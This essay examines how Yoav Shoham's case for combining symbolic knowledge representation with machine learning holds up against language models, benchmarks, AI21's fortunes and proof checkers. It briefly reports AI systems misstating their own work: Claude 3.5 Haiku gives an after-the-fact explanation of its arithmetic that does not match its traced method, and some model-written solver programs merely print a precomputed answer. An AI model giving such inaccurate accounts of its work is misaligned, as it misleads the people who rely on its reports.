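Compactness doesn't favour symbols over networks either. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a substantial tradition in information theory and machine learning that identifies understanding with compression. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats pure memorisation as the extreme case of no compression, but argues that compression is not sufficient for understanding. If a network learns a compact procedure from data, it meets Shoham's condition even if nobody wrote the procedure down.

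### Reliability and Maestro

From 2025 Shoham talked less about symbols and more about reliability. In *AI 'prompt and pray' hasn't cut it in the enterprise* (2025), he attributed businesses' slow adoption of AI to unreliable answers. In an interview with Globes (*Yoav Shoham*, 2025), he said that a business product that is brilliant 95% of the time and produces nonsense the other 5% is "dead", especially if the tasks are complex. If a task has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

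He also told Globes that AI21's customers saw "almost zero errors" from its language model Jamba, but that all models would always have some inaccuracy. That inaccuracy was the argument for Maestro, a product AI21 had launched the week before. Maestro plans, assigns and checks the work of several models and tools on one task, which is called orchestration.

Suppose a company wants a research agent and can choose among five models, four sets of tools and three ways of checking the results. This gives 60 combinations, too many to try by hand. According to AI21's description in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* (2026), Maestro learns to predict each combination's cost and probability of success, then runs simulations to find the best one. So although Maestro can use symbolic tools, it apparently chooses among them by statistical prediction. AI21's description doesn't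 mention any logical representation of the task.

Shoham came closest to the theme of his 2016 essay in a July 2025 newspaper column, *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype*. He complained that companies used the word "agent" for almost any automated process. He also argued that agents needed a shared vocabulary, a clear context and compatible incentives to cooperate, as well as a technical protocol for exchanging messages. If one agent asks another for the price of a trip, for instance, someone must already have decided whether "price" includes luggage and whether accepting a quote commits the traveller. Shoham had analysed commitment in this way for Timeful, but in the column he did not mention KR or propose that anyone use logic to settle such questions.

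In the April 2026 interview with CTech, he called language models "necessary but not sufficient" for reliability. He said the symbolic logic of the 1980s "had value, but it was limited", and he believed statistical and symbolic methods would eventually be combined. This was a much more modest forecast than the one he gave in The Batch, where he thought 2022 might be a pivotal year for that combination.

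He also told CTech that the founders had based AI21 on a thesis "centered on deep statistical learning", whereas in The Batch he had described its mission as adding symbolic reasoning. Both could be true if the founders planned to start with deep learning and hoped to add reasoning to it. But the two accounts differ on what was distinctive about the plan, and Shoham gave both years after 2017.

### AI21's fortunes

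Investors valued AI21 at $1.4 billion in 2023. A further $300 million round was widely reported in 2025 but never closed, according to CTech's *AI21 Labs*, an index of its stories about the company. Published funding totals of more than $600 million are therefore probably too high. In May 2026 AI21 cut 110 of its 180 jobs and stopped selling language models in order to concentrate on Maestro. CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported that AI21 would also stop developing Jamba, and that the cloud company Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars, mainly to get the engineers. AI21 described the deal as a commercial partnership.

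In July Shashua told AI21 he intended to leave the company and its board (Orbach, 2026, in Hebrew on the news site Ynet). Two weeks later he said he had really left three or four years before and was only now making it formal (Shahaf, 2026, also on Ynet). Shoham and Goshen stayed. By November, when Gilad (2026) interviewed them for the Hebrew edition of Globes, AI21 had changed its business focus four times and had a new product with support from Nvidia.

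These events are weak evidence about whether AI needs symbols. CTech blamed the company's decline on too little funding, too many products at once, high costs and a small home market. It put AI21's annual revenue below $50 million for several years, compared with annualised revenue of about $400 million for the French company Mistral and $200 million for the Canadian company Cohere. Both competitors also sold language models. AI21 also gave up a language model and kept the software that coordinates models and tools, so anyone who judges AI methods by commercial success could just as well count the result against purely statistical AI. But customers buy Maestro to save money and avoid mistakes, and have no reason to care how much of it is symbolic. A better test would give the same tasks to the same language model with and without symbolic tools.

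### From concepts for designers to tools for models

Shoham's 2016 essay ended with a car designer who would do better not to reinvent the wheel. In 2026 he used the image again, telling CTech that handing a mathematical problem to a calculator saves an AI system from "reinventing the wheel, and producing a flawed one". He had thought all along that statistical learning works better when it can draw on what people have already worked out.

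In 2016, a human designer drew on symbolic AI by taking an analysis of intention from the KR literature and building it into a product before any algorithm ran. From 2022, the model did so by calling a symbolic tool while answering a request. In the tennis ball example, the neural network handles everyday notions such as owning and losing, the kind for which Shoham had wanted careful logical analysis in 2016. Nobody has written down what these notions mean, and the symbolic part receives only two numbers and a minus sign.

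People still have to decide which tools a system has and what arguments each one takes. This is trivial for a calculator, but for a scheduling tool someone must decide whether every task needs a date and whether a meeting can be "done", as the Timeful team had to. Building a MRKL system could therefore involve the kind of work that Shoham defended in 2016. But AI21 tested its design on arithmetic, where the concepts had been settled for centuries, so its results can't show whether that work is worth doing.

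## How the essay's claims stand after large language models

In his 2016 essay, Shoham claimed that feature spaces sometimes require human insight, and that researchers should combine machine learning with knowledge representation. In his forecast in The Batch, he added that symbolic reasoning does not emerge from trained weights. Language models have since given reason to doubt all three claims, though not equally.

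### Whether people must supply the features

The best-known argument against relying on human insight is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), published three years after the essay. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that makes better use of computing power overtakes theirs. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton thought the methods that matter in the long run are search and learning, which can use almost any amount of it.

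The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents, because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wanted them to build in only the methods by which a program can discover such things, and to give up work like Shoham's analysis of intention.

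These examples have limited relevance to calendars because chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner. The 1997 program could search so deeply only because people had given it an exact description of the board, the legal moves and checkmate, and nobody has a comparable description of a well-planned week.

Language models are a better example for Sutton, because nobody gives them a list of properties to look at. Their builders split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers, which start out random. The network's layers combine and transform these lists, and the last layer turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right token more probable. After training on a huge amount of text, some patterns of numbers come to represent things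 that help with prediction, such as which state a city is in.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found internal patterns that represent specific concepts in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento, even though nobody had defined a "state" field in the model.

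Large language models are a bigger problem for Shoham's argument than the network that learned to recognise cats, because people often write about their commitments, and a model trained on text can learn what a deadline is. His best remaining reply is that people still choose which data to record, which tools a model can use and what counts as success.

A test in *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this reply. It simulated a year of conflicting meetings for each of ten invented users. At each of 104 steps, a model was given the times, participants and descriptions of five overlapping events and had to pick the one the user would attend, inferring the user's priorities from up to 20 past decisions. GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time and improved only slightly over the year.

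The researchers had written the priorities themselves after interviewing people in similar jobs, so they decided both what information the model received and which answers were right. They acknowledge that real decisions can depend on tiredness or mood, which a calendar doesn't record. No model can learn from a calendar that its user skips meetings when tired, just as the house-price program could not learn about traffic noise. This supports Shoham's claim about human insight, but not his view of where that insight should come from.

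### Scheduling with and without a solver

In 2024 language models were still poor at scheduling meetings. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested them on problems such as finding the earliest half hour on Monday when two busy people are both free. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 48.9% of the calendar problems.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report success rates of 82.9% for GPT-5.4 and 93.0% for Gemini 3 Flash in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, which they later updated with newer models. These results are only roughly comparable with those from 2024, because the researchers used samples of 50 problems and had another language model grade the answers. They also found that some calendar problems had several valid solutions but the answer key listed only one, so the true success rates may be higher.

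They then tested whether a symbolic planner helps. A language model translated each problem into PDDL, a formal language that describes actions by their preconditions and effects, much as Shoham's logic of intention does. A conventional planner searched for a solution, and the language model repaired the description if something went wrong. Besides calendars, the tests included classical planning problems that require long sequences of dependent steps, such as delivering packages by truck and plane.

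| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Package delivery | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Moving crates between depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the classical problems, but Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well without it. The planner helped neither model much on the calendar problems.

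A solver may not help if the model describes the problem to it incorrectly. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that answered directly with models that wrote a program to find the answer. The tasks were calendar, meeting and trip planning, and logic puzzles. Direct answers did better in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task. Most of the failed programs that the researchers sampled had stated a constraint wrongly, for example by treating a start time as an end time. Like the calculator in a MRKL system, a solver can't detect such a mistake. Some programs did no solving and just printed an answer the model had already worked out.

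Solvers are more useful on larger problems. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on factory schedules, nurse rosters and university timetables, often with hundreds of constraints. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced valid schedules for 84.0% of 470 plainly worded problems. Its score fell to 61.5% when the researchers changed the names and phrasing and shuffled the constraints, leaving the mathematics the same. A solver works from a formal description, so the wording doesn't affect it.

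They also let nine of the models write solver code for the reworded problems. GPT-5.4 rose from 8.5% to 39.6%, and on one family of factory problems it went from solving none to solving all 100. But six of the nine did worse with code, and one of them fell from 34.7% to 14.6%. The direct scores may understate what the models could do, because the prompt told them to write only the schedule, without reasoning. Stronger models have since come out.

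A solver is no longer needed for most small calendar problems. It's harder to tell whether an explicit data model is still needed. Li and colleagues let a small model keep and edit a stored list of the user's priorities, such as which attendees matter most. The list alone reduced the model's error rate only from 45% to 41%, but adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) reduced it to 12%. The researchers don't report results for the same training without the list, so it's unclear how much the list contributed.

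*PM-Bench* (2026) tests something closer to what Bratman and Shoham meant by intention. An agent takes on tasks for later and has to do each one at the right moment of a simulated week, while busy with something else. The agents struggled mainly with judging when to act, and less with remembering the tasks. A store of dated intentions like Timeful's might help with tasks tied to a time, but it would help less with tasks tied to an event, because the agent still has to notice the event.

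### Whether reasoning can emerge from trained weights

Shoham's example in The Batch was long addition, which GPT-3 could not do. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) taught multiplication, a harder task, to GPT-2 Small, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. The model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, without a calculator or written steps. Its training examples included the intermediate steps at first, and the researchers gradually removed them. Training on questions and answers alone did not get beyond four-digit numbers.

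*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers. The network computed products of pairs of digits, stored them, and retrieved them to work out later digits of the answer. People use the same partial products when they multiply on paper. A network trained only on questions and answers failed to learn this method, but it succeeded when the researchers also trained it to keep track of a running sum.

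These results refute the claim that such reasoning can't emerge in a network's weights. Shoham's comparison with schoolchildren holds up better, because these networks learned multiplication only when researchers showed them the steps or gave them a strong hint.

General-purpose models can use stranger methods. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59:

1. One set of features estimates the rough size of the sum.
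2. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
3. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, of carrying the 1. This is a clear case of the after-the-fact explanations Shoham complained about in 2026.

The first step works with approximate sizes and has no exact rule. The second resembles looking up an entry in an addition table, so one could reasonably call it symbolic. At least in this case, neither "symbolic" nor "statistical" is enough on its own to describe what the network does.

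By late 2026 there was much stronger evidence that AI can reason. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem concerns two ways of computing a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are:

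- Determinant: *ad* − *bc*
- Permanent: *ad* + *bc*

The determinant remains fairly easy to compute for larger tables, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications required for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

It's hard to see what more a model would have to do for this to count as "real" reasoning, though someone could still deny that it does. Whether the model reasons by manipulating symbols internally is a separate question, which the proofs don't answer because a proof consists of symbols no matter what produced it. Models also often write out long chains of steps before they answer, so part of the symbolic work happens in the text and not in the weights. Under the definition of understanding that Shoham and Leyton-Brown proposed in 2024, the internal mechanism doesn't matter.

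### Joining models with proof checkers

According to Aaronson, both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have versions in Lean, a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Lean checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, and nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Lean is therefore a symbolic partner in the strictest sense, and it does more than the calculator in a MRKL system because it can reject a model's proof.

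Programmers can use the same approach to prove that software has certain properties. This used to be extremely slow: verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The company did this with a partner called Theorem. The work divides roughly as follows:

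- Someone states a property in a formal language, for example that a program never crashes with a memory error.
- The model writes a proof. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found in the library.
- The checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

A proof guarantees only the property it states. In one of Anthropic's examples, which involves a library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't rule out crashes on longer inputs or wrong results on short ones.

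It is also easy to state the wrong property. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This mistake is easy to spot in sorting, but it would be much harder to spot in a property like "the assistant never breaks a commitment", because someone would first have to decide what a commitment is and when a person has released the assistant from it.

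The best current argument for the kind of analysis Shoham defended is probably that, as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove makes up more of the remaining work. But language models can also help write formal statements, and nobody has shown that people trained in knowledge representation write better ones than other careful programmers.

In other combinations the symbolic part guarantees less. *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for routing and scheduling problems. The language model picks one of four strategies, such as repairing a broken solution or polishing a good one, and ordinary programs then change the solution and check it against the constraints. A user can trace which strategy and tool led to each change, but has no guarantee that the final solution is the best one.

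Models on their own remain less consistent than their best scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had previously gotten wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Still, 86% is well short of the reliability that Shoham demanded of business products.

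This doesn't show that symbols would solve the problem. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. If a model misreads a picture, a calculator or proof checker will work from the misreading.

### What KR researchers propose now

People who build agents are adopting explicit representations for practical reasons. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that record tasks, agents and the current state of the work as explicit graphs, so that several agents can divide a job and recover from failures. The survey lists "ontology engineering", which includes giving agents a shared vocabulary, as a future direction. Shoham asked for such a vocabulary in his 2025 newspaper column.

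In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed what should follow Cyc. They propose a library of knowledge modules that an engineer could install as easily as ordinary software. Each module would record where its knowledge came from and in which contexts it applies. Language models would help to draft the modules, and people would check them. The researchers blame Cyc's limited influence partly on restricted access, so they want the new library to be open-source and run by a nonprofit foundation.

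Their case for it is uneven. They write that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, but they cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT, which doesn't show how well models that can prove theorems do arithmetic. Income tax is a better example, since its rules are already written down and taxpayers need to know how the program reached its result. They also acknowledge a precedent that weakens their case. The Winograd schema challenge asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and its designers expected it to require common sense. Programs now do well on it without any explicit store of commonsense knowledge.

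Like Shoham, Chaudhri and colleagues want to combine curated knowledge with learning and to reuse existing formal accounts of time, events and human psychology. But they mainly want a resource that programs can consult while running, whereas Timeful's designers drew on the literature before they built the app.

They come closest to Shoham when they discuss teaching. They complain that computer science students rush to write code before working out what a task involves, and they want courses to teach students to make hidden assumptions explicit and write clear specifications. Students could learn these skills without using a knowledge base, and Timeful's designers needed the same skills to decide which items should get a checkmark.
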